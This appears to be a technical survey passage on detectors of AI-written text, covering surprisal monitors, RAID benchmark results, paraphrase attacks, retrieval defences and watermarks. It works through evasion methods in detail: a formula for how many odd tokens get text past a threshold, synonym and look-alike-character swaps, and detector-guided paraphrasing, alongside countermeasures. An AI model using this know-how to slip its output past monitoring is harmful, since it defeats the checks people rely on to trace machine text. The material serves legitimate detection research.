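Suppose a low-surprisal monitor flags any text with a mean surprisal below 2.5 nats, and a 200-token text averages 2.0. A writer inserts eleven tokens with a surprisal of 12 nats each, which means that the scoring model gives each a probability of about 1 in 163,000. If the other surprisals stay the same, the new mean is

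$$\frac{200 \times 2.0 + 11 \times 12}{211} = \frac{532}{211} = 2.52$$

and the text passes. Ten insertions would have left the mean at 2.48, just below the threshold. The inserted tokens make up 5% of the new text and a quarter of its total surprisal.

For a text of $n$ tokens with mean $\bar{s}$, a threshold $\tau$ and insertions of surprisal $u$, the number $k$ needed to reach the threshold is

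$$k \geq \frac{n(\tau - \bar{s})}{u - \tau}$$

The number of insertions needed grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a 50-token message with the same mean surprisal would need only three. With less surprising words, at 6 nats each, the 200-token text would need 29 insertions, which a reader would be more likely to notice.

The insertions barely move the median. If the original surprisals follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, their median is about 1.39 nats, and eleven insertions raise it to about 1.50. A token of 12 nats affects the median no more than a token of 3 nats, because both are above the middle. Raising the median by half a nat would take about 44 insertions.

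A monitor could therefore use the median to resist this kind of evasion, but it would lose some signal because the median ignores how unlikely a writer's rarest choices are.

Another defence is to average over short stretches. A ten-token window with nine ordinary tokens and one insertion has a mean of

$$\frac{9 \times 2.0 + 12}{10} = 3.0$$

while a window without an insertion stays at about 2.0. If the monitor divides the text into 21 such windows, the eleven insertions can affect at most eleven of them. The rest are as predictable as before, so the monitor could flag a text for having too many predictable windows, whatever its overall mean.

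Short windows are noisy, though. If the surprisals are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, about 7% of untouched windows would reach 3.0 by chance. One high window is therefore weak evidence of an insertion, but several in a row are stronger evidence. Filters that flag high-perplexity chatbot prompts can use windows to look for strings of odd tokens.

In real text, an inserted word also changes the surprisal of the tokens after it. If each insertion added a total of 4 nats to the tokens that follow, eight insertions would pass the threshold instead of eleven. Repeating the same odd word is less effective because later copies are less surprising than the first.

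Bao and colleagues found that making word order less natural can weaken detection, even without any new words. They swapped two neighbouring words in each long sentence of ChatGPT's writing. Across the three collections, the AUROC of mean log-likelihood fell from 0.94 to 0.81, and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.96 to 0.86. On news articles alone, the AUROC of mean log-likelihood fell from 0.96 to 0.74.

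### What normalisation repairs

Binoculars normalises surprisal by dividing it by expected surprisal, which works well when a text's subject is unusual. Suppose a machine-written text has a mean surprisal of 2.0 nats and an expected surprisal of 2.5. Its score is 0.80, so Binoculars flags it. If a more unusual subject raises both numbers by 30%, to 2.6 and 3.25, the score is still 0.80 and Binoculars still flags the text. A monitor that only flags text with a mean surprisal below 2.5 would miss it.

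Normalisation may also help writers with a plain vocabulary. Hans and colleagues cite earlier work in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of English essays by non-native speakers. When they tested Binoculars on a similar collection, it classified 99.67% of the essays correctly, with or without grammar corrections.

It offsets much less of the effect of a stray odd word, because inserting one adds 12 nats to the total surprisal but only an ordinary amount to the expected total. The table continues the 200-token example. It assumes an expected surprisal of 2.5 nats at every position, with a standard deviation of 2, and ignores any effect of the insertion on later tokens.

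| Score | Original text | With eleven insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 2.00 | 2.52 |
| Surprisal minus entropy | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| Binoculars | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| Variance of surprisal | 4.0 | 8.7 |

Fast-DetectGPT's score drops from a typical value for machine text to a typical value for human text, and Binoculars also classifies the text as human. Six insertions would be enough to raise the Binoculars score above its threshold of 0.901. The number of insertions needed depends on how far the original text was from each detector's threshold, so this result does not show that Binoculars is generally weaker than a plain average.

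The tokens after an insertion may help correct the score, because an odd word can leave the model less certain about what follows, which raises the expected surprisal. But to keep the text below 0.901 after eleven insertions, each insertion would have to add about 5.7 nats to the expected surprisal of later tokens without raising their actual surprisal. Both would probably rise, so the correction is likely to be partial.

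Measuring how much surprisal varies doesn't obviously solve the problem either. In this example the variance more than doubles, and Basani and Chen found high variance was typical of human essays. Two of DivEye's features therefore move in the direction the evader wants. Its classifier could still learn to recognise the abrupt jumps that insertions cause if its training data included such texts.

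Even with normalisation, detectors can also flag human texts that a model has memorised. Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, and flagged three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried.

### Misspellings, synonyms and look-alike characters in RAID

In 2024, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues published *RAID*, a benchmark for testing detectors on altered text. It has more than 6 million machine-written texts from 11 models, covering eight kinds of writing such as news, recipes and poetry. They set the detectors' thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on unaltered human writing. They made the alterations without knowledge of the detectors, so the results don't show what an adversary who adapts to a detector could do.

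The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that five of the detectors each caught. GLTR and Binoculars use token probabilities. RADAR is a classifier trained on examples of human and machine text, and GPTZero and Originality are commercial products.

| Detector | Unaltered | Misspellings | Synonyms | Look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 62.6 | 59.8 | 31.2 | 24.3 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 78.0 | 43.5 | 37.7 |
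| RADAR | 70.9 | 69.5 | 67.5 | 59.3 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 66.2 |
| Originality | 85.0 | 78.6 | 96.5 | 9.3 |

Replacing words with synonyms roughly halved the detection rates of GLTR and Binoculars but had little effect on RADAR or GPTZero. Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", lowered the rates of GLTR and Binoculars even more. These characters look the same to a reader but change the tokens that the scoring model receives.

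Misspellings appear to reduce detection only slightly, but this may be because RAID contains so few of them. Dugan and colleagues misspelled only a fifth of the words that had a common misspelling, whereas they replaced every character that had a suitable look-alike. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how detectors handle a text in which many words are misspelled.

Some alterations made detection easier, as replacing words with synonyms did for Originality. Dugan and colleagues found the same effect in an older classifier trained on GPT-2's output. They suggest that the language model they used to choose synonyms had similar training data, so its substitutions made the texts more like those the classifier had learned from.

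A generator can also produce less predictable text from the start. Some open models have a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens they have already used. This penalty reduced detection rates by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, Binoculars detected all the texts GPT-4 wrote by always choosing the most likely token, but only 0.1% of those Mistral wrote with random sampling and the repetition penalty.

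### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later tests confirm that synonyms are a serious problem for surprisal-based detectors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) used 720 machine-written and 1,440 human texts from RAID and a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts each detector caught, with any scoring model in brackets.

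| Detector | Unaltered | Misspellings | Synonyms | Look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood (GPT-Neo) | 21 | 19 | 9 | 11 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69 | 65 | 22 | 8 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 38 | 33 | 11 | 61 |
| Binoculars (Falcon-7B) | 74 | 72 | 30 | 16 |
| RADAR | 24 | 22 | 16 | 0 |

The synonym swaps replaced about a fifth of the words in a typical text. The misspelling edits left 22% of the texts unchanged, which supports the explanation that RAID's misspellings were too rare to matter.

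Shill and Nandi also measured how far synonyms moved each score, as a fraction of the original gap between the human and machine averages. Under mean log-likelihood, machine text moved 93% of the way towards the human average, and human text moved in the same direction by 77% of the gap. Under Binoculars, the shifts were 74% for machine text and 30% for human text. Shill and Nandi attribute the larger shift in machine text to its many high-probability words, whose probability can fall further when a less likely synonym replaces them.

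When only the machine text had words swapped for synonyms, the AUROC of mean log-likelihood fell from 0.75 to 0.51, close to chance. When both the human and machine text had words swapped, it was 0.73. The signal was still there, but no single threshold suited both altered and unaltered text. The 0.51 figure is more relevant to deliberate evasion, since ordinary writers have no reason to swap their words for synonyms.

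Look-alike characters have less predictable effects. With GPT-Neo as the scoring model, they reduced Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from 69% to 8%. With GPT-2, they raised it from 38% to 61%, but the detector also flagged 70% of human texts altered in the same way. An evader who doesn't know the scoring model could therefore make detection more likely by using them.

Inserting invisible characters between the letters of machine-written texts raised the AUROC of mean log-likelihood from 0.75 to almost 1, as long as the human texts had none. When the human texts contained the characters too, the detector flagged 98% of the human texts. Although these characters are rare in ordinary writing, they probably lower mean surprisal because the same one recurs at regular intervals and the model soon learns to predict it.

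Defenders can undo most of these character tricks by cleaning the text before they score it. When Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters and replaced look-alikes with the letters they imitate, every detector recovered its original detection rate on texts with invisible characters. On texts with look-alikes, the rates returned to between 86% and 104% of their original levels. Cleaning needs some care, because using a much longer list of look-alikes altered 15% of clean texts and caused more false positives in four of the nine detectors. Cleaning also doesn't reverse synonym swaps, because synonyms are ordinary words.

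*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) reports similar weaknesses. When words were replaced with synonyms, Binoculars missed 70% of machine-written texts and Fast-DetectGPT missed 73%. When characters were replaced with look-alikes, each missed 98%. The paper's own detector compares a text's perplexity before and after shuffling it. It missed fewer than 1% of the texts with look-alike characters, but still missed 32% of those with synonyms. This suggests that using perplexity differently can reduce the problem without removing it.

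DivEye also detects AI-written text less often when the text has been altered. Across RAID's alterations, which include paraphrase, its detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 93.6% to 80.5%, while Binoculars' rate fell from 79.0% to 69.3%. DivEye still detected more, but unlike Binoculars, it had been trained on texts from the same benchmark. The results for altered text are averages over many alterations, so they don't show how DivEye handles unusual words in particular.

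Even the recent tests mostly use text from older generators. RAID's machine-written texts date from 2023, and Shill and Nandi warn that newer models could change the numbers. In most of their tests, the generator mattered more than the alterations. On unaltered text, the AUROC of Binoculars ranged from 1.00 for ChatGPT to 0.43 for the open model MPT with random sampling. Swapping in synonyms, the most damaging alteration for Binoculars, lowered its overall AUROC by 0.18.

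## What paraphrasing does to detectors of AI-written text

A paraphrase can go beyond swapping synonyms by changing the grammar, splitting or joining sentences, and reordering the points. Such thorough rewriting can help machine-written text evade a surprisal-based detector, but it sometimes makes the text easier to catch. The result depends on whether the writer rewrites the text once, rewrites it several times, or uses a detector's score to choose the wording.

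### Why a paraphrase can be easy to predict

The paraphraser is often a language model, which tends to choose likely words just as the original generator did. Someone with a thesaurus might turn "The committee rejected the proposal" into "The panel spurned the proffer", in which most of the words are unusual. A language model is more likely to write "The committee turned down the proposal", which is about as ordinary as the original.

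Whether paraphrasing raises or lowers a text's surprisal depends partly on the scoring model. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used Meta's open model OPT-13B both to write watermarked text and to score it. The text had a mean perplexity of 5.2. One rewrite by a different model raised this to 7.7 or 8.1, depending on the paraphraser, an increase of about 0.4 nats in mean surprisal.

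By contrast, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* that paraphrasing made text more predictable. They had Llama-3-8B rewrite machine-written texts from MAGE, a collection that includes the output of older models, and scored the results with the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Mean perplexity fell from 14.9 to 9.3, or by about 0.5 nats, though this conversion is rough because the researchers averaged perplexities rather than surprisals. They suggest that perplexity fell because the paraphraser was a better model than those that wrote the originals.

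The human texts in that comparison had a mean perplexity of 15.0, almost the same as the machine texts before rewriting. A monitor using mean surprisal would therefore have had difficulty telling them apart until the paraphrase lowered the surprisal of the machine texts. If the monitor flagged everything below 2.5 nats, as in the earlier example, a typical machine text would have passed at 2.7 nats before the rewrite and been flagged at 2.2 after it.

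Paraphrasing text with a second model replaces the original generator's typical phrasing with the paraphraser's. This probably helps evade detection most when the scoring model resembles the generator more than it resembles the paraphraser. When the scoring model is more like the paraphraser, paraphrasing can make the text easier to detect.

### DIPPER and the detectors of 2023

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of paraphrasing in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. Most paraphrasers then rewrote one sentence at a time, so they built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that rewrites whole paragraphs and takes the surrounding text into account. They trained it on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels and added controls for how much to change the vocabulary and order.

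The researchers tested five detectors on passages of about 300 tokens from three generators, with thresholds set to give a 1% false-positive rate. One detector, which looked for a watermark, withstood paraphrasing better than the others. The table shows the percentage of GPT2-XL's continuations of Wikipedia text that the other four detected. OpenAI's classifier was trained on examples of human and machine text, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. RankGen is a model for recognising well-written continuations, and the researchers thought it might also work as a detector.

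| Detector | Original | Light rewrite | Heavy rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 70.3 | 28.7 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6 | 19.2 | 14.8 |
| GPTZero | 13.9 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| RankGen | 13.5 | 15.8 | 28.5 |

DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 70.3% to 4.6% after a single paraphrase, so one rewrite can defeat a detector that depends on token probabilities. The other three detectors missed most of the text even before it was paraphrased, so their results are weaker evidence about paraphrasing. DetectGPT was also weak on newer generators, and at the same false-positive rate it caught none of GPT-3.5's unparaphrased continuations.

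RankGen flagged more passages after rewriting, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to the paraphrases being poorer continuations of the opening text.

Evading a detector is only useful if the text keeps its meaning. Krishna and colleagues checked this with an automatic similarity score. Human paraphrases of the same paragraph average 0.76 on this score, and unrelated paragraphs from the same book average 0.09. After the heavy rewrite, 94% of GPT2-XL's passages and 88% of GPT-3.5's scored above 0.76 against their originals. They also report that human raters found the meaning well preserved.

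Measures of overall similarity can miss small changes that matter, such as a wrong date. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, looked for such changes in the output of 11 commercial "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine text to pass as human. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, date, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were not reported speech, so rewording them did not necessarily make the text false. When only numbers, dates and names are counted, ten of the 11 tools still altered at least one in a fifth or more of the documents.

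### Searching a store of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence, called retrieval, that does not use surprisal. The company that runs a language model stores everything the model writes. To test a new text, the company searches the store for the passage most similar in content and flags the text if the match is close enough.

In one version, a program converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{y}_i$, that represents its meaning, and does the same for the new text, $\mathbf{y}'$. The score is the highest cosine similarity between the new text and any stored passage:

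$$\text{score} = \max_i \frac{\mathbf{y}' \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}$$

An exact copy scores 1, and a paraphrase scores lower but usually higher than an unrelated text. A second version that worked better found the best match with BM25, a standard search method that looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. It then measured how many words the new text shared with that match.

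At a 1% false-positive rate, retrieval with BM25 caught 96% to 98% of the most heavily paraphrased answers to questions, while DetectGPT caught 0% to 8%. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million passages, retrieval's detection rate for paraphrases fell from 98% to 97% for text based on books and from 90% to 80% for text based on Wikipedia. Retrieval worked poorly on short texts, catching fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when it had only 20 words to search with.

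Krishna and colleagues expected that paraphrasing a text several times would change its meaning too much. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this by running passages through the paraphrasing model DIPPER five times. Retrieval detected almost all of the passages after one round of paraphrasing but fewer than about 60% after five.

It is hard to tell how much of the meaning survived. Human raters gave 70% of the paraphrases a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving content across the five rounds, but only 61% in the last round. In a separate test with LLaMA-2 as the paraphraser, 83% overall received a 4 or 5. A language model that answered questions about the passages scored 97% on the originals and 95.5% after five rounds of DIPPER.

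A survey by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, notes that retrieval might fail because the text no longer means the same thing or because the search misses a good match. Evasion would fully succeed only in the second case. The human ratings don't settle which explanation is right. By the fifth round, about four in ten passages no longer had a high rating for content, which is close to the share that retrieval missed, but the raters saw text from a different generator.

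Storage is a small part of the cost. In 2023, ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month. Assuming 500 tokens of output per visit, Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month's output would take up 5 terabytes, about as much as a portable hard drive holds. One search would take about 130 seconds on a laptop and much less on a company's servers.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the company has to keep its users' conversations and let other people search them indirectly. Someone could use the search to try to find out whether the store contains a particular piece of private information. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users such as teachers, answering only yes or no, and restricting the number of searches. These limits would also make it harder for an evader to try one rewrite after another. An evader can't download the store and test rewrites in private, as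 they could with an open scoring model.

A store of past outputs covers only one company's models, not open models that people run on their own computers. Retrieval can also produce false accusations. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a chatbot to paraphrase a student's own essay. The paraphrase goes into the store, and a later search flags the student's original as machine-written. This trick worked every time in their experiments.

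### One ordinary rewrite against newer detectors

Newer surprisal-based detectors withstand a single ordinary rewrite much better than DetectGPT did. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, used 1,800 human texts and four open generators, and had each generator rewrite its own output. At a 1% false-positive rate, rewriting lowered Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from 91% to 78% and Binoculars' from 94% to 83%.

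The detectors did much worse when the same generators rewrote human text. Fast-DetectGPT caught 31% of these rewrites and Binoculars 15%. Perrone and Romano link the difference both to the origin of the text and to how much the rewriting changed it. A rewritten human text probably keeps many of the writer's facts, names and ordering, which the model would not have produced itself. These detectors may therefore miss a paraphrased human draft more often than a paraphrased machine draft.

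Paraphrase also backfired in *Detecting the Machine* (2026). When a small language model lightly reworded ChatGPT's answers, they became easier to detect, apparently because the model added its own patterns to ChatGPT's. After a second, heavier round, every detector still had an AUROC of at least 0.857 on one of the two collections. Detection rates at a fixed threshold showed a different pattern from the AUROCs, because many scores moved towards the middle of the scale.

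### SurpMark

*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) presents SurpMark, a detector designed to use patterns that may survive rewording. Chen and Khisti observed that machine text is more likely than human text to return to a predictable token right after a surprising one, so SurpMark measures how surprisal changes from one token to the next.

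It first sorts the tokens into a small number of levels, usually six or seven, from predictable to highly surprising. It then estimates how often each level follows each other level:

$$\hat{M}(j \mid i) = \frac{\text{number of times level } j \text{ follows level } i}{\text{number of times any level follows level } i}$$

For example, suppose there are only two levels, low (L) at 1 nat and high (H) at 4 nats:

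```
Text A:  L L H L L H L L H L L H
Text B:  L L L L H H L L L L H H
```

Both texts have a mean surprisal of 2 nats and the same variance, so a monitor using only those measurements could not tell them apart. But in text A, every H that isn't the last token is followed by an L, while in text B only one in three is. If these were long texts with the same patterns, SurpMark would treat A as more typical of machine-written text.

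To make the decision, SurpMark compares the text's table of transitions, $\hat{M}_T$, with one table from known machine text, $\hat{M}_P$, and another from known human text, $\hat{M}_Q$. The generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence (GJS) measures how different two tables are:

$$\text{GJS}(A, B) = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha} D(A \,\|\, C) + \frac{1}{1+\alpha} D(B \,\|\, C), \qquad C = \frac{\alpha A + B}{1+\alpha}$$

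Here $\alpha$ is the length of the reference text divided by the length of the text under test, so $C$ is a weighted average of the two tables. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The final score is

$$\Delta = \text{GJS}(\hat{M}_P, \hat{M}_T) - \text{GJS}(\hat{M}_Q, \hat{M}_T)$$

A low score means the text is closer to the machine reference than to the human one, so SurpMark flags texts that score below a threshold.

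The transitions are most useful for recent generators, whose overall distribution of surprisal is close to that of human writing. On text from GPT-5-chat, SurpMark had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.50 for both mean log-likelihood and Binoculars and 0.43 for Fast-DetectGPT. However, SurpMark had an advantage because its machine reference consisted of 300 texts by the same generator on the same kind of material. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 31% of GPT-5-chat's news texts, while Fast-DetectGPT caught 2%.

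Chen and Khisti tested paraphrase on three collections by older generators, using a paraphraser based on T5, a Google model. Rewording the test texts lowered SurpMark's AUROC by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Fast-DetectGPT lost 1.5 to 2.7 points. (On one collection, another table in the paper swaps Fast-DetectGPT's starting value with that of a different detector. If the paraphrase table has them the wrong way round, Fast-DetectGPT's largest loss would be 5.2 points.)

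These losses are far smaller than DetectGPT's. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, one rewrite with a T5-based paraphraser lowered its AUROC from 0.97 to 0.60. The generators and texts differed, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that newer detectors withstand paraphrasing better.

Chen and Khisti also instructed a generator, GPT-J-6B, to write stories that detectors would find hard to identify. SurpMark's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.94 to 0.79. This is closer to deliberate evasion, but the generator received no detector scores as feedback. GPT-J-6B is also an early model that wasn't trained to follow instructions, so a newer model might lower AUROC further.

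### Repeated and guided rewriting

Repeating an ordinary paraphrase seems to add little against detectors that do not use a store. Cheng and colleagues compared one round of paraphrasing with three on 2,000 machine-written texts from MAGE. The table gives the percentage of texts that each of six detectors caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The RoBERTa and MAGE detectors, like RADAR, are classifiers trained on examples. The MAGE detector has an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test texts.

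| Detector | Unaltered | One rewrite | Three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large | 16.3 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-Base | 18.2 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| MAGE | 76.8 | 61.6 | 58.5 |
| RADAR | 12.4 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| GLTR | 17.4 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

One rewrite raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.87 but left its detection rate almost unchanged. GLTR's AUROC also rose, from 0.73 to 0.78, even though its detection rate fell by more than two-thirds. A narrower spread of perplexities may explain this. Rewriting made the texts more predictable on average but also more alike, reducing the standard deviation of their perplexity from 10.4 to 3.9. It may have removed some of the extremely predictable texts, which are the easiest to catch at a strict threshold.

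By the third round, GPT-4o's average rating of the texts' quality had dropped from 4.75 to 4.26 out of 5. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a possible reason why further rounds change so little. A language model that keeps paraphrasing its own paraphrases soon settles into a cycle of similar versions, each highly predictable from the one before. A monitor scores the text without the previous version, so this is not direct evidence that the text has low surprisal. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, which used different models for scoring and rewriting, perplexity kept rising slightly, from 7.7 after one round of DIPPER to 8.7 after five.

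A detector's score is much more useful to an evader than another round of ordinary paraphrasing. Sadasivan and colleagues found that one paraphrase reduced the detection rate of OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large from 100% to about 92% at a 1% false-positive rate. Choosing the lowest-scoring of ten paraphrases reduced it to 80%. (The paper's introduction gives a larger drop, to 60%.)

Cheng and colleagues used a detector's score to guide the rewriting. With RoBERTa-Large as the guide, detection rates fell by an average of 88% across eight detectors, including two for watermarks. Fast-DetectGPT's rate fell from 32.3% to 0.3%. The guided rewrites had mean perplexities between 14.3 and 17.1, close to the human average of 15.0, so guidance reversed the drop in surprisal that ordinary paraphrasing had caused.

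An evader could guide the paraphrasing with a different detector from the one they wanted to defeat. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors learn similar features of human writing, so text that passes one tends to pass others. Keeping a monitor's scores secret may therefore offer less protection than its builder hopes, because an evader can practise on a public detector.

Robustness to an ordinary paraphraser is thus weak evidence of robustness to a guided one. An ordinary paraphraser chooses words without regard to any detector, so it can move a detector's score in either direction, while a guided one favours words that move the score in the direction the evader wants. On the same collection of texts, Fast-DetectGPT withstood ordinary paraphrasing but not guided paraphrasing. SurpMark lost less than one point under ordinary paraphrasing, but that result may not predict how it would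 perform against a guided paraphraser.

### Detectors trained on paraphrases

A defender can also train a detector on rewritten text. RADAR's builders alternated between training it to catch rewrites and training a paraphraser to evade it. This seems to help with ordinary paraphrases, since one rewrite by Llama-3-8B raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.88 in tests by Cheng and colleagues. Guided rewriting, however, lowered its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 12% to between 3% and 8%, depending on the guide. RADAR kept a larger share of its detection rate than Fast-DetectGPT did, but its rate was low to begin with.

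Wang and colleagues tested RADAR on a newer rewriter. They took 92 human passages from US federal agencies, had language models rewrite them in a stereotypical AI style, then ran the results through an open humanizer with 12 billion parameters. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the human originals, RADAR also flagged 5% of the humanized texts, so it did no better than chance at that threshold. Its AUROC, which covers all thresholds, was 0.65.

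RADAR had flagged only 4% of the AI-styled drafts, so the humanizer was not the main cause of this failure. Those drafts were rewrites of human text, which Perrone and Romano also found hard to detect. In their tests, RADAR caught only 12% of human text that a model had rewritten, compared with 67% of text that a model had written from scratch.

Humanizing the drafts made them easier for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars to distinguish from human writing. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.69 and Binoculars' from 0.54 to 0.65, although both still missed most of the texts at the 5% false-positive rate. A commercial humanizer that promises undetectable text may therefore evade one detector but not another.

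The best result came from Jev, a general-purpose model that gives probabilities for the possible answers to a question. Wang and colleagues asked it whether a human or an AI had written each text. Jev had an AUROC of 0.86 on the humanized texts and caught 57% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. But they used the test passages to set the threshold for that rate, which a real monitor could not do. When they instead accepted whichever answer had the higher probability, Jev labeled 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

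Some other detectors were trained on rewritten text. Wang and colleagues mention DAMAGE, whose builders examined 19 humanizers before training a detector, and DeBERTa-ConPara, whose builders left tests on humanizers for future work. Such training has to be updated as new rewriters appear, and developers can use a publicly available detector to guide the design of the next rewriter.

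## Why watermarks respond differently to paraphrase

Paraphrasing can make machine-written text more or less predictable, so it can raise or lower a surprisal score. It usually weakens a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that the company running the generator puts into the text using a secret key. A rewriter without the key can strengthen that pattern only by luck.

### The green list

Many later schemes build on the one that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It adds a few steps each time the model chooses a token:

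1. A program combines the key with the preceding token to produce a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and the same preceding token always give the same lists.
3. It adds a fixed bonus, $\delta$, to the model's raw score for every green token. This multiplies the token's weight by $e^{\delta}$ before the program rescales the probabilities to total 1.
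4. The model draws its next token from the new probabilities.

The detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the language model. If the green list takes up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, someone writing without the key should hit it about that often. For a text of $T$ tokens, of which $g$ are green, the z-score gives the number of standard deviations above that expectation:

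$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

About 3 in every 100,000 unmarked texts get a z-score above 4 by chance. With 200 tokens and half the vocabulary green, an unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens, and the detector flags it at 129 or more. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a bonus of 2, texts of this length averaged 159.5 green tokens, a z-score of 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

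### What a rewrite removes

Replacing a token weakens the watermark at two positions, because each token affects the green and red lists for the next one. The new token and the token after it each have an even chance of being green. Positions where both the token and its predecessor are unchanged are unaffected. The table applies this to the average 200-token text.

| Change | Positions that keep their pattern | Expected green tokens | z-score |
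|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 of 200 | 159.5 | 8.4 |
| 11 odd words inserted | 189 of 211 | 161.7 | 7.7 |
| 60 tokens replaced in one block | 139 of 200 | 141.4 | 5.8 |
| 60 tokens replaced, none adjacent | 80 of 200 | 123.8 | 3.4 |
| All tokens replaced | 0 of 200 | 100 | 0 |

Eleven odd words were enough to get the earlier 200-token example past a low-surprisal monitor, but they barely affect the watermark, because its detector counts each token once, however strange it is. A rewriter has to change a large part of the text to get below the threshold, and scattered changes work better than changes in a single block.

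Knowing the key would make the watermark much easier to remove. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text from a stricter version of the scheme, which never uses red tokens. Someone who knows the lists can create 400 red tokens by changing 200 tokens, which lowers the z-score to 6.3. Without the key, changing 200 tokens creates only about 200 red tokens and leaves the z-score near 19.

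### Why predictable text carries little watermark

The bonus has a large effect only where more than one word is likely. Suppose two words are equally likely and one of them is green. A bonus of 2 raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%. After "Barack", however, "Obama" might have a probability of 99%. If "Obama" is red and the remaining 1% is split evenly between green and red tokens, the bonus lowers its probability only to 96%. The model almost always writes "Obama" whichever list it is on, so the word provides almost no evidence of a watermark.

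Most of the texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector missed had low entropy, often because the model was repeating human writing it had memorised. When they left out the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy, the detector caught all the others. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) shows how few words may be available by marking eight places in a 55-word sample paragraph where a similar word could have worked.

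A watermark is therefore weakest in the predictable text that a low-surprisal monitor flags most readily. If a model recites the US Constitution, the text is very predictable to the monitor, but the watermark key can change almost none of the words. Someone who asks a watermarked model for less predictable wording may get past the monitor while giving the watermark more word choices to influence.

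### SynthID-Text

Google uses a different scheme, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how the scheme chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The key and the last four tokens determine several scoring rules, each of which scores every token in the vocabulary 0 or 1.

In a version with three rules, the system draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, and the same token can appear more than once. It pairs them up and keeps the one in each pair that scores higher under the first rule, breaking ties at random. The four winners compete under the second rule, and the last two under the third. The detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a text, and this average should be about 0.5 without a watermark. If all eight candidates are the same token, that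 token wins whatever the key is.

This tournament leaves the probability of each token unchanged when averaged over the random numbers that the key produces. It should therefore make text no more or less predictable, and Dathathri and colleagues found no significant difference in perplexity. A surprisal monitor would be unlikely to detect this watermark.

A four-token context makes the pattern more fragile than a one-token context, because changing one token can disturb five positions instead of two. If a rewriter replaces 10% of tokens at random, about 81% of positions keep their pattern with a one-token context but only 59% with a four-token context. If the rewriter replaces 30%, the figures are 49% and 17%. But a longer context has the advantage of making it harder for outsiders to work out the pattern from samples of the model's writing.

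### How much survives a paraphrase

Early tests suggested that watermarks could survive paraphrase. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the green-list paper, reports tests in which GPT-3.5 and the paraphraser DIPPER rewrote watermarked text. The AUROC was above 0.999 before the rewrite. Afterwards it was still above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for originals of about 600.

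Fourteen graduate students also tried to remove the watermark by hand, with gift certificates for the best. They weakened it more than either program did, but the detector still caught their rewrites after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Paraphrases tend to reuse some names and phrases from the original, and each reused fragment keeps a little of the watermark's pattern.

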